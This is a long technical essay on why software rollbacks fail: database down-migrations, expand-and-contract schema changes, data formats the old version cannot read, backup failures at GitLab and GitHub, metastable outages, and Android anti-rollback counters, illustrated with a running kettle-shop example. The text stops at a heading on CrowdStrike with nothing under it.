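Flyway, Redgate's migration tool, accepts an undo script for each migration. Redgate's *Undo migrations* says these scripts work for changes to the schema "but not so well for undoing data changes", and that they assume the whole migration succeeded. Redgate's *Automating Flyway Undos* adds that no automated script for a database's structure could restore data that a migration has deleted. *Undo migrations* suggests keeping the database compatible with every version of the code in production, so that operators can roll back the application without changing the database.

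Prisma Next, Prisma's newer tool, has no down-migrations. According to Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery*, an engineer goes back by planning another migration whose target is an earlier structure. The tool works out the operations and marks the destructive ones. The engineer can edit the plan, for instance to copy a column's values elsewhere before dropping the column. Prisma warns that a rollback "does not resurrect data".

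In the web framework Ruby on Rails, the reverse script for a destructive migration should raise an error called IrreversibleMigration. *Irreversible Rails Migrations* does this for a migration that removes users' eye colour, with a message that the migration destroys sensitive data. Deletion may well be the purpose here, and keeping the values in a side table would defeat that purpose.

Atlas, a competitor of Flyway, calculates how to roll back a migration from the database's current state instead of relying on a script written in advance. This should help with half-finished migrations, where Flyway's undo scripts are weakest. But Atlas cannot restore the values of a dropped column either, because the database no longer contains them.

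### OpenStack gives up downgrade scripts

OpenStack is open-source software for running computing clouds. For years its separate projects, such as Nova for virtual servers and Neutron for networks, supplied downgrade scripts with their migrations. In January 2015 Fainberg, one of the developers, proposed ending this practice. Fainberg (2015) pointed out in *SQL Schema Downgrades and Related Issues* that the projects' tests checked whether upgrading and then downgrading restored the original schema, but did not clearly address the data. Fainberg suspected that the scripts existed mainly because they always had, which led people to expect them to work, and asked whether anyone would trust the data after a downgrade.

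In the same discussion, Monty objected that giving operators downgrade scripts "will imply that they work". In a parallel discussion among operators, Pipes (2015), in *SQL Schema Downgrades*, recommended migrating forwards only, testing first on a copy of the production database, and restoring a backup taken just before the migration if anything went wrong. Proulx (2015) had rolled back a live system by restoring a copy of the database, and was thankful that nothing new had happened on the system by then.

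OpenStack adopted the proposal to end downward schema migrations. *No More Downward SQL Schema Migrations* gives three reasons: many migrations rewrite data in ways that are hard to reverse, the downgrade scripts had received little testing, and nobody was asking for them. The tools would block any migration to a lower version, and new migrations could no longer include a downgrade function. Neutron had removed all of its downgrades by March 2015 (Kamyshnikova, 2015), and Nova did the same for its Liberty release (Garbutt, *no downward sql migration*).

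Bayer (2015) agreed that operators should not have the scripts, but found small ones useful for developers testing a few migrations on their own machines. Bobrov (2015) replied that a developer could instead create a new test database and migrate it up to the earlier version, and Young (2015) thought the scripts weren't worth the effort of maintaining.

A more serious objection was that restoring a backup instead of downgrading would lose the record of any servers customers had started since the upgrade, as Johannes Erdfelt noted in a message quoted by Walsh (2015). Rackspace's public cloud had always rolled forward. Walsh agreed that downgrades were impractical, but thought a bigger issue was "the anxiety the deployer will experience until a patch lands".

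OpenStack was right to withdraw scripts that few people had tested or trusted. But its advice to restore a backup instead is too broad. If a migration has only added an optional column, dropping that column loses the values in it, while restoring the backup loses everything customers have done since the backup was taken. The better answer was to avoid needing either a downgrade script or a restore. In his follow-up in *SQL Schema Downgrades* (2015), Fainberg quotes Jesse Keating on the direction Nova was taking: add new columns and tables, let the code read from both places, copy the data in the background, and drop the old tables later.

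### Replacing a column in stages

Engineers call this method expand and contract, or parallel change. Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* traces it to a 2010 talk by Joshua Kerievsky. Hodgson (2023) explains that the team first expands the system to support both the old and new schemas, and removes the old schema only when every part of the system supports the new one. Liquibase's *What is Expand-Contract Pattern?* stresses that each phase is a separate deployment. Renaming a column in one step would break either the old code or the new code while both are running.

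Suppose the kettle shop wants to replace its free-text delivery notes with a menu of three choices: doorstep, neighbour or collection. Version A of its code reads and writes the note. Version B shows customers the menu and saves their choice, and also writes a matching sentence, such as "Leave with a neighbour", into the note. Hodgson calls this a dual write. Version C still writes both but prints the delivery labels from the choice, and version D no longer uses the note.

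| Step | Code now running | Does the previous code still run? | What going back loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty choice column | A | Yes, A has not changed | Nothing |
| 2. Write to both columns | B | Yes, A finds every note | Nothing, but orders taken by A will need copying |
| 3. Copy old rows | B | Yes, B has not changed | Nothing, as the notes are intact |
| 4. Switch reads to the choice | C | Yes, B finds every note | Nothing |
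| 5. Wait | C | Yes, B still finds every note | Nothing |
| 6. Stop writing notes | D | Yes, C reads only the choice | Nothing with C, but B would print blank notes for D's orders |
| 7. Remove the note column: **point of no return** | D | D runs, but A, B and C fail | The wording of every original note |

Version A keeps working after step 1 only if the new column accepts blanks. Before step 6, the shop has to remove any rule that requires every order to have a note.

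The copying in step 3 should start only when no server still runs A. A forgotten server, like the eighth one at Knight Capital, would keep taking orders without a choice, and the copying script might already have passed that part of the table. If the shop returns to A for a while, it has to copy again afterwards and include any row whose note A has edited. According to a general guide from Prisma, teams sometimes copy the data before they change the code. They then need a second pass for whatever has changed in the meantime.

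The wait in step 5 gives people time to notice what the migration has lost. Once the labels come from the choice column, "Leave with Mrs Patel at number 12" prints as "Leave with a neighbour", and the drivers may start to complain. The shop can still put B back, which gives the drivers Mrs Patel's name again. A sensible wait is long enough for less frequent jobs to run, such as the month-end reports, since one of them may read the old column.

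In this example, the shop can safely go back until removal, because any choice can also be written as a note. Removal is permanent because few of the original notes can be recovered from the choices. With the order statuses, going back would become unsafe much earlier. Suppose the shop is replacing a yes-or-no column called "shipped" with the new status column, and version B has to write both. Neither value of "shipped" works for an order on hold, because if the shop went back to version A, "no" would get the parcel sent and "yes" would hide the order. Going back is therefore unsafe from the first order on hold, even if the shop keeps the old column for another year. The shop can avoid this by releasing the new structure first and switching on the new statuses only when it no longer expects to go back.

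### Keeping the old structure alive

After step 6, the shop could still return to B if something kept filling in the notes. A trigger, a small program the database runs whenever a row changes, can do this by copying each new choice back into the old column. The Open Practice Library's *Expand and Contract Pattern* suggests using a trigger to copy data from the old structure to the new. Copying in the other direction keeps the old structure current after the application stops using it.

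*Living in Parallel Realities* (Herrmann, Voigt and colleagues, 2016) describes InVerDa, a research prototype that does this for whole schemas. A developer describes the change in a short script, and InVerDa generates the triggers and views (virtual tables calculated from real ones) that let old and new applications work on the same data. In the paper's example, a desktop program stores tasks with a priority, while a phone app shows only the urgent tasks and has no priority column. When somebody adds a task on the phone, InVerDa gives it priority 1 in the desktop version. The developer has to supply a rule like this for any dropped column, so the values that the down-migration fills in are decided in advance.

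Herrmann and colleagues prove that their operations meet both conditions given earlier, so data survives a trip from the old structure to the new and back, and from the new to the old and back. Where one structure cannot hold some of the data, InVerDa keeps it in an auxiliary table. This protects the data, but old code still cannot interpret it. An auxiliary table could record that order 72 is on hold, but the old program does not read that table and still needs a status it can handle. The prototype also leaves rules such as uniqueness, which blocked DbSchema's reverse script, to future work.

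InVerDa normally stores the data only once and calculates the other versions on demand, so reads and writes slow down as changes between versions accumulate. Dual writes avoid that delay but store the data twice. The extra space hardly matters for a column of delivery choices, but for a table of several terabytes it could be expensive for as long as the wait lasts.

Two copies can also stop matching. A single statement can update both columns if they are in the same row, but if they are in separate databases, one write may succeed while the other fails. An overlooked program can also cause a mismatch. For instance, a customer might ring to change a delivery note, and the support team's tool might update the note but not the choice, so the parcel goes to the wrong place. The shop can look for such cases by converting every note again and counting the rows where the result differs from the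 stored choice. InVerDa has a similar problem, which Herrmann and colleagues call "separated twins". When a table is split into two that overlap, the same row can appear in both, and users can edit each copy differently. InVerDa treats the copy in the first table as the main one and keeps the other in an auxiliary table, but it cannot determine which edit was right.

Staging also takes time. The delivery notes need three releases, two schema changes and a copying job, while a careless team would have used one release and one migration. The last step, dropping the old column, is the easiest to put off, because customers gain nothing from it and it is the only step that can destroy data. But if the column stays, somebody may read stale values from it or reuse it for something else, as Knight Capital reused the Power Peg flag.

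## Data the old version cannot read or can no longer trust

Staging a migration keeps the database schema compatible with the old code. But programs also store data that no schema describes, such as log files, cached objects, queued messages and whatever a program puts in a text column. Only the program's code defines these formats, so a release can change them without a migration. The third premise, that the data are sound or that a sound copy still exists, can fail in two ways. The old version may be unable to read what the new version wrote, or it may be able to read the data, but the values are wrong.

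### Formats newer than the code that reads them

A program has to turn the objects in its memory into a string of bytes before it can save them or send them to another machine. A new version is normally backward compatible, meaning it can read the bytes its predecessor wrote, because the upgrade would fail otherwise. A rollback needs forward compatibility, meaning the old version can read a format introduced later. The compression release in AWS's example can therefore pass every upgrade test and still make a rollback fail.

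Sometimes both versions accept the same bytes but interpret them differently. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in HDFS, a file system that spreads its files over many machines. HDFS recorded the type of a storage device as its position in a list. When developers inserted a new type in the middle of the list, the number for every later type increased by one. Suppose the kettle shop had stored order statuses this way, with "paid" as 0 and "shipped" as 1, and then inserted "on hold" between them. After a rollback, the old code would read every order on hold as shipped, without showing an error message.

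Zhang and colleagues studied 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used open-source systems that store or process data on many machines. Two-thirds of the cases came from HDFS and the database Cassandra. The researchers searched the projects' bug trackers for resolved reports containing the word "upgrade", drew cases at random, and left out bugs that would also occur on a fresh installation of the new version. In 63% of the failures, the form or meaning of some data differed between two versions. The data was in storage in 60% of those cases and in network messages in the rest.

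Two-thirds of these failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in an earlier study of similar systems. Thirty-four brought down a whole cluster (a group of machines working as one system), and 20 lost or corrupted data. For 112 of the failures, the researchers could tell whether the problem was found before or after release. Developers caught only 42 of these before release, and the other 70 (63%) reached users.

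The study gives less evidence of how often rollback rescues a failed upgrade, because Zhang and colleagues did not count successful and failed rollbacks. They point out that users who solved their problem by downgrading may never have reported it, so the sample probably leaves out many rollbacks that worked. They also warn that an upgrade can damage stored data in ways that the old version cannot easily repair, and mention a 2014 upgrade at Dropbox whose damage took about two days to fix.

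The study includes a clear example of an upgrade that could not be rolled back. DUPTester, a tool the researchers built, tried upgrading Cassandra from version 3.11.4 to 4.0 with data in an older table layout that 4.0 no longer supported. Version 4.0 failed to start, but it had already written commit logs, the files in which Cassandra records changes before applying them. Version 3.11.4 does not recognise the new logs and crashes when it tries to read them, so neither version will run. Rolling back within a minute would not have helped, even though the new version had never served a customer. An operator who knew the cause could presumably move the new logs out of the way, but the rollback would then again depend on a diagnosis.

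Tests for such problems can be small. More than 80% of the failures in the study would appear when upgrading between consecutive versions, none needed more than three machines, and close to 90% needed no special timing. These figures are for upgrades, but a rollback test could probably be just as small.

### What UpFuzz found

Choosing the data for such a test is harder, because many format bugs appear only with an unusual combination of stored values. A single upgrade takes 31 seconds in Cassandra and 145 in HDFS, so trying every combination would take far too long. *UpFuzz* (Han, Sruthi P C and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for the promising combinations first.

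UpFuzz first compares the source code of the old and new versions to find which stored structures changed. It then runs randomly generated commands on a cluster with the old version, using random settings, and monitors the values in those structures just before the old version writes them to disk. When a test produces something new in those values, UpFuzz keeps the test and tries variations on it. For the most promising tests, it stops the cluster, starts the new version on the same data and repeats the same queries. A crash, an error or a different answer may indicate a bug.

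One known Cassandra bug shows why ordinary tests miss so many bugs. After an upgrade from version 2.2 to 3.0, a request for one row returned two, but only if the table's last column had been dropped and the row ended exactly at the edge of an index block, a unit Cassandra uses for searching.

The researchers ran UpFuzz on the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and HBase, another distributed database, and found 15 previously unreported format bugs. Six crashed the cluster, four lost or corrupted data, and the other five caused errors or wrong answers when the new version read old records. In one of them, data that a user had deleted came back after the upgrade. Developers have confirmed eight of the 15. Users of these systems report only about one format bug a year on average, so evidently many have gone unnoticed in mature, widely used software.

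UpFuzz mostly tests upgrades. All 15 new bugs it found arise when a new version reads old data after a complete shutdown. A downgrade appears only in its evaluation on known bugs, where one HDFS bug occurs on any downgrade, whatever the data. DUPTester's three standard scenarios are also all upgrades. Neither tool therefore measures how often an old version can read data written by a newer one. Measuring this would require the kind of test that RBS lacked, which starts from data the new version has written.

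### A vendor's instructions for going back

Sourcegraph sells a code-search tool that customers can run on their own servers. Its *Rolling back a Postgres database* explains why restoring the old schema may not be enough to undo an upgrade. The new version converts stored records in the background, and even if it ran only briefly, it may have put some of them into a format that the previous version cannot read. The old program would then start with the correct schema, but some of its features would be broken.

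Sourcegraph therefore supplies a program called the migrator, which reverses the schema and data changes in the right order. To go back several versions, a customer has to downgrade the software by one version, then the database, then the software again, and so on. Like other down-migrations, this can lose data. Sourcegraph considers the procedure an emergency operation and says customers should contact its support staff about it.

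A team can avoid most of these problems by releasing the code that reads a new format before the code that writes it, much as in expand and contract. If the team then rolls back the release that writes the new format, the previous version can still read the data. Zhang and colleagues also recommend storing a version number with the data and checking it on reading. The old program still can't read a newer record, but it can stop with a clear error instead of misreading it. Converting existing data in the background is best left until nobody expects to roll back.

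### How a wrong value spreads

Unreadable data tends to be easy to notice. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, 70% of the failures had obvious symptoms such as a crash. But a wrong value in a valid format causes no crash, and the system copies it like any other value.

Suppose the kettle shop releases a new account page. When a customer changes their phone number, the page saves their address again without the flat number. "14 Mill Road" is a valid address, so no check rejects it. Forty customers a day change their phone numbers.

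The main database sends each change within a second to its replicas, extra copies that share the work and can take over if the main machine breaks. Replicas protect the shop against a broken disk but not against a bad write, because they copy that too. A nightly job then copies the addresses into a table for planning delivery routes and another for posting catalogues. If someone later corrects the customer table, these derived tables stay wrong until somebody runs the job again. The shop also makes a backup every midnight and keeps the last seven.

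The release goes out on the morning of day 0. Parcels start coming back, but a few always do, and nobody connects the returns with the account page until the morning of day 9.

| Time | Damaged addresses | Backups the shop holds |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, before the release | 0 | Seven, all clean |
| End of day 5 | 240 | Nights of day −1 to day 5, of which one is clean |
| End of day 6 | 280 | Nights of day 0 to day 6, none clean |
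| Morning of day 9 | 360 | Nights of day 2 to day 8, none clean |

Rolling back on day 9 stops further damage but leaves 360 wrong addresses. The shop deleted its last clean backup at the end of day 6, more than two days before anyone knew it was needed.

No remaining backup can restore every address, but the engineers can use the oldest one to repair some of them. It dates from the night of day 2, when 120 addresses were already wrong, but it contains the right address for the 240 customers whose records the page damaged later. The engineers can load it onto a spare machine and copy those 240 addresses across, after checking that none of these customers has moved since. For the other 120, they can look for old delivery labels or ask the customers.

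Keeping backups for 30 days would have covered this fault, but not one that takes six weeks to notice. The cost comparison in the first section treated s, the cost of what a revert leaves behind, as a fixed sum, but here s grows as 40 more addresses are damaged each day. If each address costs £15 to put right, s grows by £600 a day and passes the £4,000 limit in that example during day 6. Monitoring for crashes and slow pages will not catch the fault any sooner. Somebody reading the new code might have noticed the missing flat number on day 0, so reading the code is especially valuable for this kind of fault.

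### Choosing a moment to return to

With only nightly backups, the shop can only return to midnight. Many databases also support point-in-time recovery, in which the operators keep a log of changes as well as backups. They restore a backup and reapply the logged changes up to the second they want. This works well when the damage happened all at once. If somebody deletes a table at 14:03 and notices at 14:05, the operators can return to 14:02 and lose three minutes of work.

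The faulty account page saved wrong addresses over nine days, while genuine orders were also coming in. Suppose the shop takes 400 orders a day and had kept a month of backups and logs. Restoring the database to the moment before the release would remove all 360 wrong addresses, but also 3,600 genuine orders. Restoring it to the end of day 4 would keep 2,000 of the orders and 200 of the wrong addresses. Any later restore point would keep more of both. Restoring the clean database and reapplying the whole log would bring back the wrong addresses along with the orders, because the log contains the addresses as the faulty page saved them.

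### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson built an e-mail system that avoids this choice (*Undo for Operators*, 2003). A program between the users and the mail server records what each request was meant to do, such as delete a particular message, before the server can mishandle it. When something goes wrong, the operator rewinds the entire system, including its operating system, to an earlier snapshot and repairs the fault however they like, such as by correcting a setting or installing different software. The undo system then replays the recorded requests on the repaired server.

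The rewind restores all the stored data at once instead of reversing one operation at a time, because faulty software may have caused damage that its records don't show. The replay has to rerun the requests, because copying the stored results forward would bring back the damage and overwrite the repair.

The method would work very well for the account page. The record would show that a customer asked to change a phone number, and the corrected page would make that change and leave the flat number alone. The shop would end up with the right addresses and all its orders.

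Replay goes wrong when a user's request depended on something the faulty system showed them. In the first section, customers bought kettles at £4. If the shop replayed an order for two kettles after correcting the price, it would charge £80 to a customer who had agreed to pay £8. The shop would also have to avoid charging the customer's card a second time, because rolling back its own system does not undo the original payment at the card company.

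Brown and Patterson dealt with the same problem in e-mail. Suppose a user reads and deletes a message, and the operator then rewinds the system and installs a spam filter that alters the message. Their system compares what the user originally saw with what the replay produces. If the difference matters, the system compensates, usually by putting an explanatory note in the user's mailbox. It can also cancel a later deletion that may have depended on the old text and let the user decide again.

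The system does not replay a request if the user has already seen it fail. For example, a user might try to create a folder with a forbidden name, see the error and choose another name. If the repair makes the first name acceptable, replaying both requests would create two folders. When the server rejects incoming mail, the system sends the sender a provisional notice and typically waits four hours before making the rejection final. An operator who fixes the fault within that time can still deliver the message.

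This was feasible because e-mail has few kinds of request. Brown and Patterson needed only 13, and the e-mail part took about two months of one person's work. An online shop has many more, and its programmers would have to write rules for comparing and compensating each.

Replay speed also limits how far back an operator can usefully rewind. In a test with 10,000 simulated users, the replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic. Because new requests keep arriving, the system reduces its backlog by only 0.3 hours for every hour it runs. Catching up would take over three hours after a one-hour rewind, and about a month after a nine-day rewind. Until then, new mail waits and users can do little more than read their old messages. These figures assume peak traffic throughout, and Brown and Patterson blamed the slow replay mainly on how their prototype opened and closed connections,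 so a modern system could be much faster. Still, the method is better suited to faults that somebody notices early.

### GitLab, 2017: backups that were not there

Every method so far requires a sound copy of the data. GitLab, which hosts software projects, discovered during a database outage that it barely had one. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes an operator's mistake rather than a bad release, but the recovery also required a sound copy.

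GitLab ran a primary database and one replica. On the evening of 31 January, heavy load caused the replica to fall too far behind, so engineers emptied it to rebuild it. When the rebuild stalled, an engineer tried to clear the replica's files again but ran the command on the primary. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

The team then checked its backups. A daily job was supposed to copy the database to Amazon's storage service, but the storage area was empty. The job used version 9.2 of the backup program, which was too old to handle the version 9.6 database, so it stopped with an error every time. The job sent e-mails about the failures, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the authentication it required. GitLab also had a service for taking snapshots of whole disks, but had not switched it on for the database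 servers because it assumed that the other backups were sufficient.

GitLab was left with the snapshots it used to fill its test environment. The automatic one was almost 24 hours old. By luck, an engineer had taken another by hand about six hours before the deletion, for an unrelated experiment. GitLab restored that one, but copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test environment used cheap, slow disks. The company estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

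The restored database also no longer matched the projects' code, which GitLab stored separately. The deletion had not affected the code, so it was six hours ahead of the database. Some proposed changes appeared open although their authors had already merged them. Projects created during those six hours still had their code but no database record, and GitLab could recreate them only in a basic form, without their discussions.

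Two details of the recovery are worth copying. Before reopening, GitLab added 100,000 to the counters that number new records, so that no new record would reuse a lost record's number. Otherwise, a link in somebody's old e-mail might have led to a stranger's project. The snapshot process had removed the webhooks, the automatic messages that GitLab sends to customers' other systems. To restore them, the engineers loaded an untouched copy of the snapshot into a separate database and transferred only the webhooks table, much as the kettle shop did with its 240 addresses.

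GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them. It began taking hourly snapshots, and planned to automate backup tests and investigate point-in-time recovery. A team that relies on reverting can check its own backups with little effort by restoring last night's and counting the rows.

### GitHub, 2018: two good copies that disagreed

GitHub, another host of software projects, had working backups and tested its restore procedure at least daily. Its *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains why the service was still degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

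During maintenance, GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast lost its connection to the company's network hub there for 43 seconds. The software that manages GitHub's databases responded by making the West Coast copies the primary ones, as its settings allowed. When the connection returned, applications began writing to the West Coast. But the East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of writes that never reached the West, and by the time engineers had worked out what to do, the West had taken nearly 40 minutes of writes that were missing in the East.

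All the data in each copy was genuine, but neither copy was complete. Switching back to the East would have discarded the 40 minutes of data written in the West, so GitHub kept the West Coast data and rebuilt the East Coast databases from backups and from the West. It accepted that many users would be unable to use the site in the meantime, because applications in the East could not cope with the delay of writing across the country.

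The backups were at most four hours old, but some databases held several terabytes, and restoring those took hours. GitHub had never had to rebuild a whole cluster from a backup. Its public estimates of the recovery time were too optimistic because it assumed that the replicas would catch up at a steady rate, but they slowed down as people in Europe and America started work.

GitHub saved the logs that contained the East Coast's few seconds of writes, and found 954 such writes in one of its busiest clusters. It could not replay them all, because some users had noticed their work was missing and redone it. Replaying a comment that its author had already retyped, for example, would produce two comments. GitHub planned to reconcile what it could automatically and contact users about the rest.

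The recovery itself caused a small loss. GitHub had paused its webhooks to protect the data, and more than five million events were waiting by the end. When it resumed sending them, about 200,000 had passed an internal time limit, and the system dropped them before the engineers noticed and extended the limit. Events in a paused queue can expire during a long recovery, even if every record is correct.

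### When the trouble outlasts its cause

A revert can also fail to help when the code and the stored records are both correct. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for a breakdown that sustains itself after its trigger is gone.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600. Some requests then take too long to answer, so the customers' software resends them, and the load rises to 1,400. When the interference stops, the capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400. A slow new release could start the same process, and reverting it would restore the capacity without removing the extra 700 requests.

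Whether the system recovers depends on how long the trouble lasted. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model in which a server can answer 35 requests per time step and customers send 30. Software acting for the customers repeats any unanswered request every four steps. The queue clears after a short surge in demand, but after a longer one it keeps growing even though customers are back to sending 30.

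If the server takes requests in order, the tipping point is a queue of about 140. The server can answer only 35 requests per step, so a longer queue means a wait of over four steps, and each new request produces at least one duplicate before the server reaches it. The server then receives at least 60 requests per step, and many of those it answers are duplicates of requests it has already answered. Reverting before the queue reaches that length ends the incident, but reverting even a little later may not.

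Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. About 45% of the triggers were either engineers' errors, such as a faulty release or configuration change, or existing bugs. Repeated requests kept more than half of the failures going. In three of the incidents they summarise, engineers rolled back a configuration but also had to do something else, such as restart servers, change a policy or turn requests away. Companies tend to publish reports only on their worst outages, so this doesn't mean that a rollback alone seldom works. But an operator who sees no improvement after a revert should not assume that the revert went wrong, or start changing other things in search of another bug.

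The usual fix is to reduce the load, and Huang and colleagues found this done in over 55% of the cases. For the kettle shop, that would mean turning away some customers who are trying to buy. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that better scheduling can prevent the problem instead. In their model, the problem disappears if the software waits longer after each failed attempt, although some customers then wait longer. They prefer to give first-time requests their own queue and answer those before any repeats.

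Their paper also describes a failure at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the number of active servers kept swinging up and down without the usual signs of overload. Turning customers away would not obviously fix that. The researchers used the company's internal account of the incident to design a new program for managing the servers, and proved that it would stabilize after the kinds of shock they considered.

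## Firmware and devices that refuse the old version or cannot be reached

In the failures described so far, operators could at least reinstall the old version. The fourth premise is that they can reach the machine and that it accepts the old version. Much software runs on phones, laptops and household appliances that belong to other people, where this is harder to take for granted than on a server in the company's own building. On these devices, a rollback can fail in three more ways. The device may be built to reject old versions. It may accept the old version but no longer hold settings or keys that this version can use. Or the update may have cut the connection needed to deliver the old version.

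Firmware is the software that a manufacturer installs in a device's permanent memory to run its hardware. It includes the bootloader, a small program that runs first when the device starts and loads the operating system. If neither the bootloader nor the operating system will start, the device can't download a repair, and engineers call it a brick.

### Two copies of the system

Many phones keep two copies of the system software to protect against a bad update. In the design described by the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*, each copy has its own set of storage partitions, called a slot. While the phone runs from slot A, it writes the update into slot B. At the next restart, the bootloader tries slot B. If the new system starts and passes an integrity check, the phone marks slot B as successful. Otherwise, the bootloader tries a few more times, then marks slot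 B as unbootable and starts slot A, which the update has not touched.

This rollback is better than what most servers have, because the bootloader can do it without a network connection, an engineer or a diagnosis of the fault. According to the project, fewer phones go to repair centres as a result.

But the fallback mainly covers failures at start-up. When a phone begins to install its next update, Android marks the current slot as successful even if the user interface keeps crashing, because the manufacturer can still send new software to fix the crashes. The update also overwrites the idle slot, so the phone can fall back by only one version.

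### A counter that only goes up

Old versions often contain security holes that newer ones have closed. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attacker who has taken control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, but would lose that control at the next restart. The attacker could install an older version of Android with a worse hole, restart the phone into it, and use the hole to make the control permanent. The attacker could then switch off updates.

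To prevent this, manufacturers can give each system image (a complete copy of the system software) a number called a rollback index. As the Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* explains, the phone stores a minimum and starts an image only if

image's rollback index ≥ stored minimum.

A phone can keep several minimums for different parts of the system, and the image has to meet all of them. The manufacturer's signature covers the index, so an attacker can't raise it in an old image without invalidating the signature.

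The index is separate from the version number, and manufacturers raise it when they fix security flaws. Suppose versions 7 and 8 both have index 3, and version 9 has index 4. A phone can go back from version 8 to version 7. Once it has run version 9 and raised its minimum index to 4, it will reject versions 7 and 8.

The minimum also needs protection, because an attacker who controls the operating system could otherwise lower it. Android's design requires tamper-evident storage, which lets the phone detect whether the operating system has altered the value. The Pixel 2 keeps its minimum in a part of the storage chip called the Replay Protected Memory Block, according to Copperhead, which makes a security-focused version of Android. Other phones use e-fuses, microscopic fuses inside the processor. Android Authority explains that an update blows one with a burst of voltage, and no software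 can restore it.

Unlike a blown fuse, protected storage can have an official reset. On Android, unlocking the bootloader sets the minimum version back to zero. The owner must confirm the unlock on the device itself, and unlocking must erase all their data, so they can then install the old system but this won't return the phone to its earlier state.

A phone with one copy of the system can raise the minimum just before starting the new version. On a phone with two slots, doing so would block the fallback copy before anyone knew whether the new version worked, so the project recommends raising the minimum only from a slot that the phone has already marked as successful.

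For systems that let users go back at any time, the project describes a more cautious rule that keeps each minimum low enough for both slots to start. If the indexes are 42 and 101 in one slot and 43 and 103 in the other, the minimums stay at 42 and 101. The phone then has to check both slots every time it starts, which can slow it down, and attackers can still exploit the holes in the older copy.

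### The Pixel updates of May 2025 and May 2026

In May 2026 Google raised the minimum bootloader version on its Pixel 10 phones to stop them from returning to bootloaders with known vulnerabilities. Owners who install the update can no longer start any older build of Android 16. 9to5Google's *Pixel 10’s May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026) quotes the warning about this in full. Google had made the same change to the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 families a year earlier.

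The warning also describes how the counter can make the two-slot fallback fail. After the update, the idle slot still holds the previous system with its older bootloader. If the owner then installs a build that fails to start, the phone falls back to the idle slot, but the bootloader there is now below the minimum, so the phone won't start from either slot. Google tells owners who install builds by hand to start the May version once and then install the full update again, so that both slots contain it. This protects them if a later installation fails, but not if the May version itself is faulty, because both slots then have the fault.

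9to5Google expects the average customer not to notice that a phone can't return to an older build, since few people try. But it points out that something can break while developers are building for Android, and a phone that can't go back may then become unusable. The site would like Google to publish recovery tools.

In January 2026, another phone maker, OnePlus, left some owners with dead phones after they tried to install older or unofficial systems. Android Authority wrote that the company was removing an "undo button" that people had used to escape battery-draining bugs and bad graphics drivers. *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (Android Authority, 2026) reports OnePlus's reply that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would allow them again in its next regular update. The company can't repair a blown fuse, but it could presumably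 reissue the older system with the security hole closed and a higher index, which would give owners the old features back by rolling forward.

Blocking downgrades is reasonable on a device that people carry around and use for banking. But one release may contain a security fix and dozens of unrelated changes, and raising the anti-rollback counter for the fix makes the others irreversible too. A manufacturer could ship the release first and raise the counter a few weeks later, once it has seen how the release behaves. Attackers could still use the old version in the meantime, so this is a poor choice for a hole they are already exploiting.

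### Old code, converted data

The two slots hold only system software. The owner's photos, messages, settings and encryption keys are in a data area that both slots share. *Userdata FS Checkpointing* (Rosenberg and Lawrence, 2018) explains that if an update changes this data before it fails, the two-slot method can't reverse those changes, and Android does not support running an old system on new data.

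Encryption keys can also obstruct a rollback. The Android Open Source Project's *Version binding* explains that Android ties each key to the system's version and security patch level. After an update, the phone has to upgrade a key before using it, and an older system can't use the upgraded key. The old copy of the key would still work after a downgrade, but Android generally deletes it soon after the upgrade. As with the counter, the purpose is to stop an attacker from restoring a vulnerable system and using the phone's keys there.

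Suppose the kettle shop now sells its own internet-connected kettle, with two firmware slots and a shared data area. The data area holds the owner's temperature settings and Wi-Fi password, encrypted with a key tied to the firmware version. One night the kettle updates itself from version 5 to version 6.

| Time | Slot A | Slot B | Shared data area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Version 5, running | Version 6, newly written | Old format, old key |
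| 02:05 | Version 5, idle | Version 6, starting for the first time | Version 6 converts the settings, upgrades the key and deletes the old one |
| 02:06 | Version 5, idle | Version 6 crashes on every attempt | New format, new key |
| 02:10 | Version 5, running | Marked unbootable | New format, new key |

At 02:10 slot A is unchanged since 02:00, and version 5 starts normally, so the bootloader treats the fallback as successful. But version 5 can't read the converted settings, just as old server software can't read a new file format. Even if the format had not changed, version 5 could not use the new key to decrypt the Wi-Fi password. Without the password the kettle can't go online, so the shop can't send it version 7.

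The owner of a kettle can reset it and type in the password again, but losing the key on a phone could mean losing everything the phone had encrypted with it.

The Android Open Source Project describes a remedy introduced in Android 10, User Data Checkpoint. When the new system starts for the first time, the phone makes a checkpoint of the data area before the system can change it. If the file system can't do this itself, an extra layer of software copies the old contents of each block into free space before anything overwrites them. The phone also postpones deleting keys. If the update fails, the phone restores the checkpoint. With this arrangement, version 5 of the kettle's firmware would have had its own settings and key at 02:10.

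The phone can no longer roll back once it commits the checkpoint, which it does during start-up, before it saves any new photos or text messages. Waiting longer would let the phone recover from more faults, but restoring the checkpoint would then delete a message that the sender's network had already recorded as delivered. The phone therefore can't roll back if a fault first appears later, when the owner tries to make a call. The checkpoint also needs free space. If the storage fills up, the phone either restarts or commits early and keeps running, depending on how the manufacturer has set it.

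### CrowdStrike, July 2024

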